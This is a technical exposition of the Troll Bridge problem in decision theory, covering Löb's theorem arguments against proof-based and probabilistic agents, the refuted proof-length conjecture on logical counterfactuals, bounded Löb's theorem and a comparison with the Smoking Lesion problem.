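The theorem "cross → U = −10" is true because the agent does not cross, and "cross → U = 10" is true for the same reason. Neither statement helps in judging whether the bridge is safe. The agent treats them differently only because PA proves the first.

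Unlike in the 5-and-10 problem, PA does not prove the theorem by refuting its antecedent. PA proves cross ↔ □⊥, so "the agent does not cross" is equivalent in PA to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove. The theorem is informative only about structures in which □⊥ is true, and the actual bridge is not in such a structure.

People disagree about whether it is reasonable for the agent to rely on this theorem anyway, and the answer depends on what one thinks a counterfactual should be.

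### Changing the fallback action

Armstrong suspected that the result depended on an arbitrary detail of the code. Demski's agent stays off the bridge if all its checks fail. If its last line were "cross" instead, the agent might cross without having proved anything good about crossing, and line 3 would no longer follow.

This is correct for the simple agent. With the fallback changed, the agent crosses whether or not it finds a proof. PA can prove that the agent crosses, there is no proof of an explosion, and the agent gets 10.

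For the agent with five checks, the change makes no difference. In the environment's code, staying off the bridge yields 0, so PA proves "¬cross → U = 0", and PA can also prove that this proof exists. Check 4 therefore succeeds whenever the agent reaches it, and PA can prove that the agent never reaches the fallback. The agent still crosses only if check 1 or check 3 succeeds, so the original proof stands. Armstrong also suggested adding checks for a payoff of −10 just before the last line, but the agent would never reach those either.

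Demski gave two replies to the objection. First, it would be worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depended on its fallback, since there seems to be no way to choose the right fallback in advance. Second, we can change the troll to match the agent. The troll is supposed to punish crossing for a dumb reason, and crossing merely because every search has failed could count as one. The modified troll therefore blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and either PA is inconsistent or the agent has reached its fallback.

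Demski had not checked the proof for this troll in detail, but it works for the agent with five checks. Suppose PA proves E and the agent crosses. If it crosses because of an earlier check, □⊥ follows as before and the bridge explodes. If it crosses because of the fallback, the bridge explodes by the new clause. Either way U = −10, so PA proves □E → E and, by Löb's theorem, E. PA also proves that staying off yields 0, so the agent stays off.

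The simple agent whose fallback is to cross fails against the matched troll in a less interesting way. It crosses regardless of what PA proves, and the troll blows up the bridge. Its policy is bad for dealing with this troll, but it doesn't wrongly conclude that the bridge is dangerous.

### Changing the order of the checks

The order of the checks matters more than the fallback. Suppose that the five-check agent considers staying off the bridge before crossing, so that checks 1 and 2 trade places, and so do checks 3 and 4. This agent crosses the original bridge safely:

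1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove "¬cross → U = 10". The first check would succeed, and the agent would stay off the bridge.
2. PA can verify this, so it proves that if the agent crosses, PA is consistent. By the troll's rule, PA then proves "cross → U = 10".
3. PA does not prove "¬cross → U = 10". Since staying off yields 0, such a proof would also prove that the agent crosses, and by line 2 PA would then prove its own consistency.
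4. So the first check fails and the second succeeds. The agent crosses and gets 10.

On the chain of worlds, this agent takes the stream at world 0 and crosses at every other world. It does well because it would act safely if its logic were broken.

In replying to Armstrong, Demski argued that the proof of an explosion still works for an agent whose order is unspecified. It fails for the order considered here because the argument requires PA to prove "cross" itself. Under the proof's suppositions, one can show that PA proves □cross, but PA cannot infer □cross from □□cross.

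A slightly different troll stops both agents. This one blows up the bridge if the agent crosses even though PA proves that it will not:

the bridge explodes ⟺ cross ∧ □¬cross

An agent that crosses in this situation is acting on the chicken rule, or on a search that has the same effect, so the troll can again call the reason dumb. The proof is shorter than the original:

1. Suppose that PA proves E and that the agent crosses.
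2. The agent must have found a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0, whichever order it uses.
3. That proof and the proof of E together give □¬cross, because they assign different payoffs to crossing.
4. So the bridge explodes, and U = −10.
5. PA therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E.

The proof does not need to derive □cross, which was the step that depended on the order. Both agents refuse to cross, but the bridge would have held, because PA does not prove that either agent stays off it.

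### Giving the agent stronger axioms

PA is consistent, so a natural remedy is to add that fact to the agent's axioms. Let PA⁺ be PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥. The new axiom is true, so PA⁺ is sound.

An agent that uses PA⁺ crosses the original bridge and gets 10. Under the troll's rule, crossing yields 10 if PA is consistent, and PA⁺ has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so the agent proves "cross → U = 10".

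But the troll was supposed to punish faults in the agent's own logic, which is now PA⁺. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA⁺ is inconsistent. The axiom ¬□⊥ means only that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem PA⁺ cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem and the three properties of □ also hold for provability in PA⁺. So every line of the original proof remains valid when □ means "PA⁺ proves", and the agent again proves that crossing yields −10.

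In the chain of worlds, the extra axiom is false at world 0, so that world doesn't count in a search for proofs in PA⁺. "PA⁺ proves φ" holds at a world if φ holds at every lower world except world 0. This condition is automatically met at worlds 0 and 1, so the agent crosses and the bridge explodes at both. From world 2 upward, the explosion at world 1 stops the agent from crossing.

The four combinations come out as follows for the simple agent:

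| Agent's logic | Theory that the troll tests | What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | Takes the stream | 0 |
| PA | PA⁺ | Takes the stream | 0 |
| PA⁺ | PA | Crosses | 10 |
| PA⁺ | PA⁺ | Takes the stream | 0 |

One could next add the axiom that PA⁺ is consistent. The new agent would cross the bridge that stopped the last one, but a troll who tested the new, stronger theory would stop it. The same happens with each added axiom, because no sound theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is what a troll matched to it would test.

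## The refuted conjecture about short proofs, and agents with limited search

The agent at the bridge treats a theorem, "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", as a forecast of what crossing would do. In 2015 a group of researchers hoped to show that such forecasts are trustworthy when their proofs are short enough. Eisenstat refuted that idea with the example behind Troll Bridge.

### The Trolljecture

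The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held a workshop on decision theory on May 4–6, 2015. There Garrabrant made a conjecture about any two statements φ and ψ:

If the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

A legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ is something that would really be the case if φ were true. When PA refutes φ, it proves both φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ for any ψ, so provability alone cannot separate sensible consequences from silly ones. Proof length might separate them, because a sensible proof works out ψ from φ, while a silly one has to refute φ first, which can take much longer. For example, suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 provably takes the $10. "If it takes the $5, it gets $5" follows from one line of the environment's code. "If it takes the $5, it does not get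 $5" requires a proof about everything the agent does before it decides.

Most people at the workshop assumed at first that such a simple idea had to be wrong. After many failed attempts to find a counterexample, they began calling the conjecture "the Trolljecture". If true, it would have vindicated proof-based agents. In a discussion of *A New Proposal for Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat said that the conjecture amounts to interpreting what these agents do as counterfactual reasoning.

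Garrabrant deliberately left three terms informal. One was "legitimate counterfactual consequence", which Garrabrant illustrated with two examples because defining it would have solved many open problems in decision theory. In the first, a fast algorithm for a puzzle called 3SAT would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. So "P = NP" is a legitimate consequence of "3SAT has a fast algorithm", and "P ≠ NP" is not, whichever of the two is true. In the second, Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a box only if it foresees that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box, which holds a small sum. "The box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", whether or not the agent is the kind that takes both.

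"Much shorter" could provisionally mean half as long. Garrabrant considered claiming only that some computable threshold works, but then no single pair of statements could have refuted the conjecture.

Garrabrant also left the proofs' starting axioms unspecified to rule out one kind of counterexample. In such a counterexample, PA cannot prove φ → ¬ψ, but a stronger theory proves it in a few lines, and that short proof is the reason for rejecting ψ.

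### Fallenstein's problem about playing chicken

Fallenstein had already published a problem that causes trouble for the conjecture. The agent uses modal UDT and chooses between a safe action and a risky one:

| Action | Condition | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | PA does not prove that the agent avoids it | 10 |
| Risky | PA proves that the agent avoids it | 0 |
| Safe | Any | 5 |

The troll who punishes crossing when PA proves that the agent will not cross enforces the same rule, so the same proof applies. PA proves that the risky action yields 0, and the agent takes the safe one. PA does not prove that the risky action yields 10, because the agent would have taken it if PA did. The conjecture therefore implies that the risky action would have yielded 0. Intuitively it would have yielded 10, because PA has no proof that the agent avoids it. A program that takes the risky action without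 reasoning gets 10.

Fallenstein traced the error to the worlds the agent consults. Modal UDT in effect treats every structure that satisfies PA's axioms as a possible world, and judges an action by what happens in the worlds where the agent takes it. In the ordinary natural numbers, this agent takes the safe action. It takes the risky action only in nonstandard structures where some number codes a "proof" that the agent won't take it, because the search then has the effect of the chicken rule. Those are exactly the structures in which the risky action yields 0.

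The agent's failure on Fallenstein's problem is important, even though every agent does badly on some problem. For any agent, one can write an "evil" problem that rewards others for acting differently from it, but that agent could not have done better by choosing differently, since it would still have matched itself. In other problems, PA cannot prove what the actions lead to, and the missing proofs are a sign that the choice may be poor. There is no such sign in Fallenstein's problem, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each action. The agent's choice even counts as optimal by a standard that Fallenstein had proposed earlier.

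### Eisenstat's counterexamples

Eisenstat's first counterexample also has a safe action that yields 5. The risky action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent uses modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule and, at each payoff, considers the safe action first. Eisenstat's argument reduces this agent to a single rule:

1. The agent looks for a proof that the safe action yields 10. PA proves that it yields 5, so such a proof would also show that the agent avoids the safe action, and the chicken rule excludes that.
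2. The agent then looks for a proof that the risky action yields 10. If there is one, it takes the risky action.
3. If there is none, it finds the easy proof that the safe action yields 5, and takes the safe action.

So the agent takes the risky action exactly when PA proves that the action yields 10. The simple agent at the bridge follows the same rule, so taking the risky action is equivalent to □⊥. PA therefore proves that the risky action yields 0.

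Fallenstein noticed that the first step seemed to assume that PA is sound, although an argument inside PA can assume only that PA is consistent. Eisenstat replied that PA can verify how the chicken rule works, so if PA proved that the agent avoids an action, it could also prove that the agent takes it.

The conclusion holds if the chicken rule tests the risky action first. If it tests the safe action first, the agent takes the risky action and gets 10, much as reordering the checks lets the agent cross the original bridge. Fallenstein's problem does not depend on the order of the tests.

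The simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* avoids this complication because its agent has no chicken rule and makes only one check. PA proves "if the agent takes the risky action, the payoff is 0". It does not prove "if the agent takes the risky action, the payoff is not 0", because in some structure that satisfies PA's axioms and makes □⊥ true, the agent takes the risky action and gets 0. If a missing proof counts as infinitely long, the conjecture implies that the agent would have received 0 if it had taken the risky action.

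The conjecture also has a stranger consequence, that arithmetic would have contained a contradiction if one short program had returned a different number. This follows because PA proves that if the agent takes the risky action, PA is inconsistent, and does not prove that if the agent takes it, PA is consistent.

A defender could answer that Garrabrant wanted to exclude examples like this one. PA⁺, which includes the consistency of PA as an axiom, has a very short proof that the risky action yields 10. But PA⁺ also proves everything that PA proves, including that the risky action yields 0, so moving to PA⁺ leaves it unclear what the conjecture implies about this example. As Eisenstat pointed out, the example also works for other extensions of PA, provided that the environment tests a theory at least as strong as the agent's.

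### Reasoning from an action back to its cause

Eisenstat uses the way the proof works to argue against the view that 0 is the right answer and that intuitions about impossible suppositions are simply unreliable. The proof starts from the supposition that the agent takes the risky action, and infers that the agent's search must have found a proof. But the search causes the action, so this inference runs from an effect back to its cause. It is logically valid, but people mean something else when they ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

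For ordinary causes, we can block such inferences by cutting the arrows into the action in a causal diagram. In a similar diagram for Eisenstat's example, one arrow runs from the result of the proof search to the action, another from the action to the payoff, and a third from PA's consistency to the payoff. If we cut the arrow into the action and set the action to the risky one, the search still fails, PA is still consistent, and the payoff is 10. But PA's axioms give no way to make this cut, because the formula φ → ψ doesn't indicate whether φ causes ψ, ψ causes φ, or neither.

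Eisenstat had considered a milder reading when presenting the first counterexample, on which counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. Someone who reasons only in PA does not know that PA is consistent. That could excuse having no view about the risky action, but it does not explain why the reasoning gives the agent's choice control over whether PA is consistent, through a mechanism that no one expected to exist. One reader suggested that the agent might coherently think, "if I freely choose this, I thereby make arithmetic inconsistent", but mostly did not believe it.

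### LaVictoire's revised conjecture

Patrick LaVictoire tried to save the idea in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop. The revision adds the knowledge that PA lacks. Adding "the agent takes the risky action" to the axioms of PA⁺ makes them inconsistent, because PA⁺ proves that the agent takes the safe action. Every statement can be proved from inconsistent axioms, but some have much shorter proofs than others.

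For a given set of axioms, let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ, or infinity if there is none. LaVictoire's *valuation* of φ is:

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

This number lies between 0 and 1 and is used as a probability. If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,900, then ν(φ) is 0.99.

In Eisenstat's example, a payoff of 10 follows in a few steps from the environment's code, the supposed action and the consistency of PA. The shortest proof LaVictoire could find of a payoff of 0 is longer because it goes through Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the valuation of a payoff of 10 should be close to 1 and the valuation of a payoff of 0 should be close to 0, which matches intuition. LaVictoire conjectured, without much confidence, that the correct counterfactuals are those with high valuations once one has added enough axioms stating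 that PA is consistent, that PA⁺ is consistent, and so on. The conjecture was about judging an agent from outside, and LaVictoire did not say what an agent that chose by these valuations would do.

Valuations do not quite obey the laws of probability. The probability of φ should equal the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". LaVictoire sketched a case where φ has a valuation of about 0.67 and the two parts sum to at least 0.79. The measure also depends on which facts count as axioms. One commenter noted that the contradiction behind a payoff of 10 is much easier to spot if Gödel's second theorem is already an axiom, although mathematicians routinely reuse what they have proved.

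Eisenstat then refuted a version of the new conjecture that adds the soundness of PA instead of its consistency. The example needs a statement X that has nothing to do with the agent and that has no short proof or disproof:

- The risky action yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. The safe action yields 5.
- The agent takes the risky action if PA has a short proof that this yields 10. Otherwise it takes the safe action.

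No such short proof exists, so the agent takes the safe action. Suppose it took the risky one instead. By the agent's code, PA would then have a short proof that the risky action yields 10, and since PA is sound, the action would yield 10. This argument takes only a few lines and works whether X is true, false or undecidable. A proof that the payoff is 0 would disprove X, and X has no short disproof. The valuation therefore strongly favors 10, even if X is false and the risky action would really have yielded 0.

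LaVictoire added a note to the post that the revised conjecture fails too. The commenter who had raised the point about axioms was less sure, seeing nothing counterintuitive in an argument that only infers from an action what must have produced it. The commenter conceded that the original conjecture had failed because of this kind of inference, but still wanted to allow some of it, because an agent has to infer from its own action what a logically related program does. An agent barred from all such backward inference could not tell that its copy will cooperate if it cooperates itself.

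Eisenstat thought there was nothing deep about the second counterexample, which only exploits how easy it is to write down statements that are hard to evaluate. Despite the counterexamples, *Counterfactual Induction* later used proof length as the basis for an algorithm that gives definite answers about impossible worlds.

### Putting mathematical statements in causal order

If backward inference is the problem, one remedy is to put mathematical facts in an order and let a supposition change only what comes after it. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* compares two ways to do this. One draws arrows between statements, with no loops, and lets a change spread only along the arrows. The other ranks all possible worlds, including inconsistent ones, and picks the highest-ranked world in which the supposition holds. The post proves the two approaches equivalent. Both fail if two statements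 are counterfactual consequences of each other but lead to different worlds. The post does not settle whether such a pair exists.

A related post from July 2015, *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*, lets counterfactual worlds assign probabilities to statements. If each statement must be either true or false, some of these worlds make φ true and ψ true but "φ and ψ" false.

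At the May workshop, another participant had proposed testing logical counterfactuals against three axioms that Galles and Pearl published in 1998 for causal ones. In this test, "if x, then y would hold" means "PA proves x → y". Two of the axioms always hold under this definition, but the third, reversibility, can fail. It requires that if x and w together lead to y, and x and y together lead to w, then x alone leads to y. Let y and w be the same statement, and let x be a statement that does not imply it. Both conditions are then trivially true, but x does not lead to y.

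*A New Proposal for Logical Counterfactuals* treats proof length as time. A statement with a proof of length k becomes available at time k, and influence runs only forward. Daniel Satanove objected that this describes an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length, while other agents search in a more directed way. Satanove thought the order should reflect how an agent learns theorems rather than a fundamental property of mathematics.

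Eisenstat doubted both kinds of order and suspected that a solution would have to use neither. If the order depends on what the agent knows, the agent can suppose a different outcome only for facts it has not yet learned. But in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the box is full and still has to consider what would follow if it were otherwise. If the order is objective, there must be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122, which seems absurd.

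Eisenstat knew of only one proposal that both defined a causal network of statements and gave good answers in easy cases, and it was unsatisfying. It puts the agent's decision first and makes everything else depend on it. This works wherever a proof-based agent does well, but it fails on Eisenstat's counterexample because it treats whatever provably follows from the action, including the inconsistency of PA, as an effect of the action.

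### Agents with a limited search

The agents discussed so far can find out whether PA proves a statement, however long the proof is. A real program must eventually stop searching. One reader of Demski's post thought this limit might keep the program from refusing to cross, and considered two meanings of □. If □ means "PA proves", Löb's theorem applies, but the agent may never find the harmful proof. If □ means "the agent's search finds a proof", it describes a system with finitely many theorems, which cannot contain PA, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski replied that a limited prover based on PA can still prove a form of Löb's theorem about itself, given some extra assumptions.

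Eisenstat had already dealt with limited search in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Suppose the agent checks only proofs up to length n. It takes the risky action if one of them shows that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes the safe action. The earlier proof using Gödel's theorem still works, because PA can check a successful search whether or not the search has a limit. So PA still proves that the risky action yields 0.

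The limit n appears in this proof only as a written number, so the length of the proof is of order log n. A limit of a million has seven digits and a limit of a trillion has thirteen, so raising the limit by a factor of a million hardly lengthens the harmful proof.

PA also proves that if the agent takes the risky action, it gets 10. One can run the agent's whole search, see that it fails, and conclude that the agent does not take the risky action, which makes the implication true. But every proof of this implication is longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found one and taken the risky action. So both implications have proofs, and the misleading one has a much shorter proof. This refutes the conjecture without relying on infinitely long proofs.

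In this example the environment still asks whether PA is inconsistent at all, with no limit on length. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies even when every mention of provability has a limit. Let □⟨m⟩φ mean that φ has a proof of at most m characters. Critch counts characters because a proof with only three lines could have a line too long for any computer. The theorem concerns a formula p(k) about a number k:

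If PA proves that □⟨f(k)⟩p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold K such that PA proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

The theorem has conditions on the proof system and on the limit f(k):

- The proof system must be able to represent every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations. PA qualifies if it writes numbers in binary. Its traditional notation, in which 5 is SSSSS0, is too long.
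- Let ℰ(k) be a bound on how many characters the system needs to prove that a given proof of k characters exists. The system must also be able to prove that this bound holds.
- The function f must be computable, and it must eventually outgrow ℰ(c log k) for every constant c.

Critch expects ℰ(k) to be roughly proportional to k for practical theorem provers. In that case f only has to grow faster than log k, and f(k) = k is more than fast enough.

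The proof follows the ordinary one while keeping track of lengths. The self-referring sentence becomes S(k), equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that ℰ(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Combining two proofs adds their lengths and a constant, and proving that a proof of at most g(k) characters exists takes up to ℰ(g(k)) characters. For large k the total stays below f(k), so the theorem's assumption applies. This gives a single proof, of fixed length, that S(k) holds for all large k. Adding a line of about log k characters that names a particular k turns this into a proof of S(k) for that k. The resulting proof is within the limit g(k), so p(k) follows.

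The theorem applies to a bridge where both the agent and the troll have limits on proof length. The agent crosses if it finds a proof of at most n characters that crossing yields 10. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves a contradiction in at most h(n) characters. Let E(n) be the statement "if the agent with limit n crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that E(n) has a proof of at most n characters and that the agent crosses.
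2. The agent must have found a proof of at most n characters that crossing yields 10.
3. Together these proofs show, in about 2n characters, that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also prove, in about ℰ(n) characters, that the agent's search succeeds and that it therefore crosses.
5. So PA has a proof of a contradiction with about 2n + ℰ(n) characters. If h(n) is somewhat larger than this, the bridge explodes.
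6. PA therefore proves □⟨n⟩E(n) → E(n) for all large n. By the bounded theorem, it proves E(n) for every n above some threshold.

The only difference from the original bridge is that PA can prove this one is safe. PA can determine whether it has a contradiction of at most h(n) characters by checking the finitely many candidates. But above the threshold, any proof that crossing yields 10 must have more than n characters. If the agent found a proof of n characters or fewer, it would cross safely, and E(n) would be false. The agent therefore refuses to cross, although a longer proof of safety exists.

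A longer search helps only if the troll's limit stays fixed. The proof of safety then has a fixed length, and an agent with a high enough limit finds it and crosses. If the troll's limit grows with the agent's, the proof always remains too long for the agent to find.

The bounded theorem guarantees that a short proof of E(n) exists. An agent that checks all proofs of up to n characters will find it once n is large enough, but an agent that searches selectively may miss it. Missing the proof makes no difference to what the simple agent does, because it crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing is safe.

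## The version with probabilities

So far, every agent that refuses to cross has needed a proof before crossing, so they cannot take a calculated risk. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski therefore criticizes the proof-based agent's reasoning but not its decision.

An agent that assigns probabilities doesn't have this excuse, because it should cross if it thinks the bridge will probably hold and it values reaching the far side enough. But the same kind of proof leads this agent to refuse too, which looks to Demski like an outright mistake.

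### The agent and the troll

The agent has a probability distribution P, which gives every statement of arithmetic a number between 0 and 1. This includes statements about the agent itself. It follows three rules in order:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(¬cross) = 0, stay off the bridge.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation. If the two are equal, stay off the bridge.

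Rule 3 is ordinary evidential decision theory. Rules 1 and 2 are a form of the chicken rule, and they cover the cases where a conditional expectation would be undefined.

The troll counts a crossing as dumb if it came from rule 1:

the bridge explodes ⟺ P(cross) = 0

This formula doesn't need to mention crossing, because the agent always crosses when P(cross) = 0. The payoffs are the same as before.

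### What the argument assumes

The proof that crossing ends in an explosion relies on four assumptions:

- **P respects logic.** It gives probability zero to every statement that PA refutes.
- **P obeys the laws of probability if PA is consistent.** Together with the first assumption, this means that P gives probability one to everything PA proves.
- **PA can prove both of these facts about P.** This requires a formula of arithmetic that defines P.
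- **PA can reason about the agent's rules and the troll's rule.**

To work out what the agent then does, we need a fifth assumption, that P gives positive probability to every statement PA does not refute. Some of the later results also require that PA can prove this.

The argument fails without the third assumption. If P respected logic but PA could not prove it, PA could not derive from the existence of a proof about crossing that the agent believes the proof's conclusion. Benson-Tilsen's derivation fails in a similar way for an agent that does not know its own search order.

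One can define a suitable P by going through the statements of arithmetic in order, accepting each one that PA and the earlier choices prove, rejecting each one they refute, and tossing a coin for the rest. P(φ) is the probability that this process accepts φ. No program can compute such a P, so this agent is as idealized as the ones with halting oracles. Demski calls the idealization logical omniscience, since the agent believes everything that follows from its axioms.

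In the comments on the post, Demski points out that "respecting logic" can mean either giving probability zero to whatever PA refutes or giving probability one to whatever PA proves. These are equivalent if PA is consistent. An inconsistent PA would prove and refute every statement, so P could not do both. The choice matters because the argument takes place inside PA, which cannot rule out its own inconsistency. With the first meaning, if PA were inconsistent, P would give probability zero to everything, including crossing. Rule 1 would then make the agent cross, and the bridge would explode.

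### The proof

Let E again be the statement "cross → U = −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose □E: PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent must have crossed because of rule 1 or rule 3, since rule 2 only ever keeps it off the bridge.
4. If it was rule 3, then P(cross) is above zero, and the conditional expectation of crossing is −10, because P respects the proof of E.
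5. PA also proves that staying off yields 0, so the conditional expectation of staying off is 0. Rule 3 would have kept the agent off the bridge.
6. So the agent crossed because of rule 1, which means that P(cross) = 0.
7. The bridge therefore explodes, and U = −10.
8. E, which follows from line 1 alone, since lines 2 to 7 show that if the agent crosses, then U = −10.
9. □E → E, which no longer depends on any supposition.
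10. E, from line 9 by Löb's theorem.

Line 3, as in the original proof, is an inference from the action back to whatever produced it. Here the agent doesn't need a proof that crossing is safe, only a high enough expectation, but line 4 rules out such an expectation.

PA therefore proves E, and the agent is certain of it. By the fifth assumption, P(cross) is zero only if PA refutes "the agent crosses", and if PA is sound, it cannot refute that sentence for an agent with a chicken rule. So rule 1 does not apply. Under rule 3, the agent compares −10 with 0 and takes the stream. The bridge would have held, because the troll's condition is false.

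### Two ways to calculate the risk

Let B be the statement P(cross) = 0, the bad reason for crossing. Suppose the agent gives B a probability of 1%. Someone weighing the risk in the obvious way would treat this as the chance of an explosion:

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8

This is far better than the 0 from the stream. But the agent's own conditional expectation for crossing is −10.

The two results differ because PA proves that crossing and B are equivalent. If B is true, rule 1 makes the agent cross. If the agent crosses, E implies that the payoff is −10, which happens only if B is true. P must therefore give both statements the same probability:

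| What might happen | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses and B is true | 0.01 | −10 |
| The agent crosses and B is false | 0 | 10 |
| The agent stays off the bridge | 0.99 | 0 |

The conditional expectation of crossing uses only the first two rows:

(0.01 × (−10) + 0 × 10) / 0.01 = −10

The obvious calculation uses the probability of B before supposing that the agent crosses, but the agent uses the probability after supposing that it crosses, which is 100%. Reducing the 1% to one in a billion would make the first row less likely, but it would still be the only row in which the agent crosses.

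It may seem odd that the agent gives crossing a probability of 1% and also gives a 1% probability to the claim that this number is zero. But B is a statement of arithmetic about a complicated function, and PA cannot settle it. If PA can prove the fifth assumption, B is in fact equivalent to □⊥:

- Suppose B is true. Then PA refutes "the agent crosses". PA can verify this refutation and work out that rule 1 makes the agent cross, so PA also proves that the agent crosses. This is a contradiction in PA.
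- Suppose instead that PA is inconsistent. Then PA refutes everything, so P(cross) = 0 and B is true.

The 1% is therefore the probability the agent assigns to PA being inconsistent. The new troll blows up the bridge in exactly the same circumstances as the original, so the two versions are the same problem for this agent.

### An explosion that costs almost nothing

The proof hardly depends on the payoffs. Demski considers an explosion with a payoff of −0.000001 instead of −10. On the obvious calculation, crossing with a 1% risk of explosion is worth about 9.9. Even someone 99% sure that the bridge would explode should cross, since a 1% chance of 10 is worth about 0.1. The risk would outweigh the reward only if the chance of a safe crossing fell below about one in ten million.

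The agent still refuses to cross if an explosion is worth −0.000001 instead of −10. Every line of the proof remains valid, because line 5 requires only that an explosion be worse than the stream. The agent becomes certain that crossing would yield −0.000001, and it prefers 0. Raising the reward for a safe crossing to a million makes no difference either, because the agent assigns that outcome probability 0.

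*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* states the problem in terms of expected value from the start. Its troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that crossing has a positive expected value. In the paper's example, the agent gains 1 from a safe crossing and loses 0.0001 in an explosion, which has a prior probability of 0.0001, yet it still refuses to cross.

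These cases answer a commenter who blamed the refusal on excessive caution. The commenter thought that an agent would cross if it gave PA's consistency a reasonable probability, cared enough about reaching the far side and did not mind the explosion too much. Demski replied that the agent maximizes its expected payoff rather than preparing for the worst case, but the proof leaves the worst case as the only one in the calculation.

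### Sauer's objection

Demski's post at first contained only the version for proof-based agents. Andrew Jacob Sauer objected in a comment that an agent with a reasonable way of handling logical uncertainty would cross. Such an agent would be confident, though not certain, that it was consistent, so the expected payoff of crossing would be positive, and crossing for that reason would not be a sign of inconsistency. Sauer added that surviving would give the agent useful outside evidence that it is consistent.

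Demski agreed that it seems the agent should cross, but replied that if the proof of an explosion is valid, the agent will believe its conclusion with 100% confidence once it sees the proof, however uncertain it was before.

This reply depends on a valid proof, and Sauer identified the line where the original proof fails. According to that line, if the agent crosses, PA has proved something good about crossing. But an uncertain agent could cross without such a proof, because a rule of thumb that gives crossing a 99% chance of success would be enough.

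Sauer was right about that line, and Demski then added the version with probabilities to the post. Its proof replaces the faulty inference with a weaker one, that the agent crossed either because of a good expectation or because of rule 1. A rule of thumb that gives a 99% chance of success cannot give the agent that good expectation, because the proof supposes that PA has already proved E, and an agent that respects logic would then have to give up the rule of thumb.

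Sauer also doubted that a proof that crossing yields −10 would show that the agent will not cross, since an inconsistent agent might cross anyway. The new proof allows for this by showing only that crossing would have to come from rule 1, not that the agent will stay off the bridge.

Sauer still objected to the assumption of logical omniscience. An agent that has not found the proof might assign crossing a high expected utility and cross. Sauer found it counterintuitive that a perfect reasoner would refuse to cross while a more limited one would not. Demski answers that the agent only has to respect the proofs it can find and eventually find this one. For a bounded search, this relies on the version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved. A limited agent may well cross until it finds the proof. This happens with logical inductors, which are algorithms that revise their probabilities for mathematical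 statements over time.

### When a tie leads to crossing

Rule 3 keeps the agent off the bridge when the two expectations are equal. Demski chose this tie-breaking rule arbitrarily, to reduce the number of cases in the proof. For an agent that crosses when there is a tie, Demski makes the troll also blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of a tie. The proof then works as before.

With the usual payoffs, the original troll would have been enough. Under the proof's suppositions, the expected payoff is −10 for crossing and 0 for not crossing, so there is no tie to break.

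The tie rule matters only if the explosion and the stream both have a payoff of 0. An agent that stays off the bridge when there is a tie then proves that crossing yields 0, so it stays off and gives up the payoff of 10 for a safe crossing. For an agent that crosses when there is a tie, the original proof fails, because crossing on a tie does not set off the original troll. With the modified troll, the proof works again, so the agent expects 0 from both actions, crosses because of the tie, and gets 0.

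### The Smoking Lesion comparison

Demski compares the agent to someone facing the Smoking Lesion problem. EDT is usually read as recommending against smoking in that problem, because smoking is evidence of a lesion that causes cancer. In the standard version, given in the forum's entry *Smoking Lesion*, the person would rather smoke than not, with or without cancer.

The two problems correspond as follows:

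| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible internal fault | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Action it leads to | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm it causes | Cancer | The troll's explosion |
| Reason for abstaining | Smoking is correlated with cancer | A proof links crossing to the explosion |
| Why abstaining seems senseless | It does not remove the lesion | It does not make PA consistent |

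The two problems correspond most closely in the fourth row. In both, the agent avoids an action because taking it would reveal a fault in the agent, even though the action does not cause the fault.

Demski now thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", partly because he is dissatisfied with how the original is set up. The tickle defense, a well-known reply on behalf of EDT, shows one weakness in that setup. If the lesion works by giving people a taste for smoking, then a person who notices that taste already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking adds no more, so EDT allows it. Whether EDT gives the wrong answer therefore depends on details that the standard story leaves out. Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* constructs a variant to overcome an objection to the classic problem.

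The tickle defense does not help at the bridge, because the chicken rule prevents the agent from having the self-knowledge that the defense relies on in the smoker's case. The agent would have to learn by introspection that B is false before deciding whether to cross. But P gives B and crossing the same probability, so if the agent were certain that B was false, P(cross) would be zero. That would make B true, and the agent would cross and be blown up.

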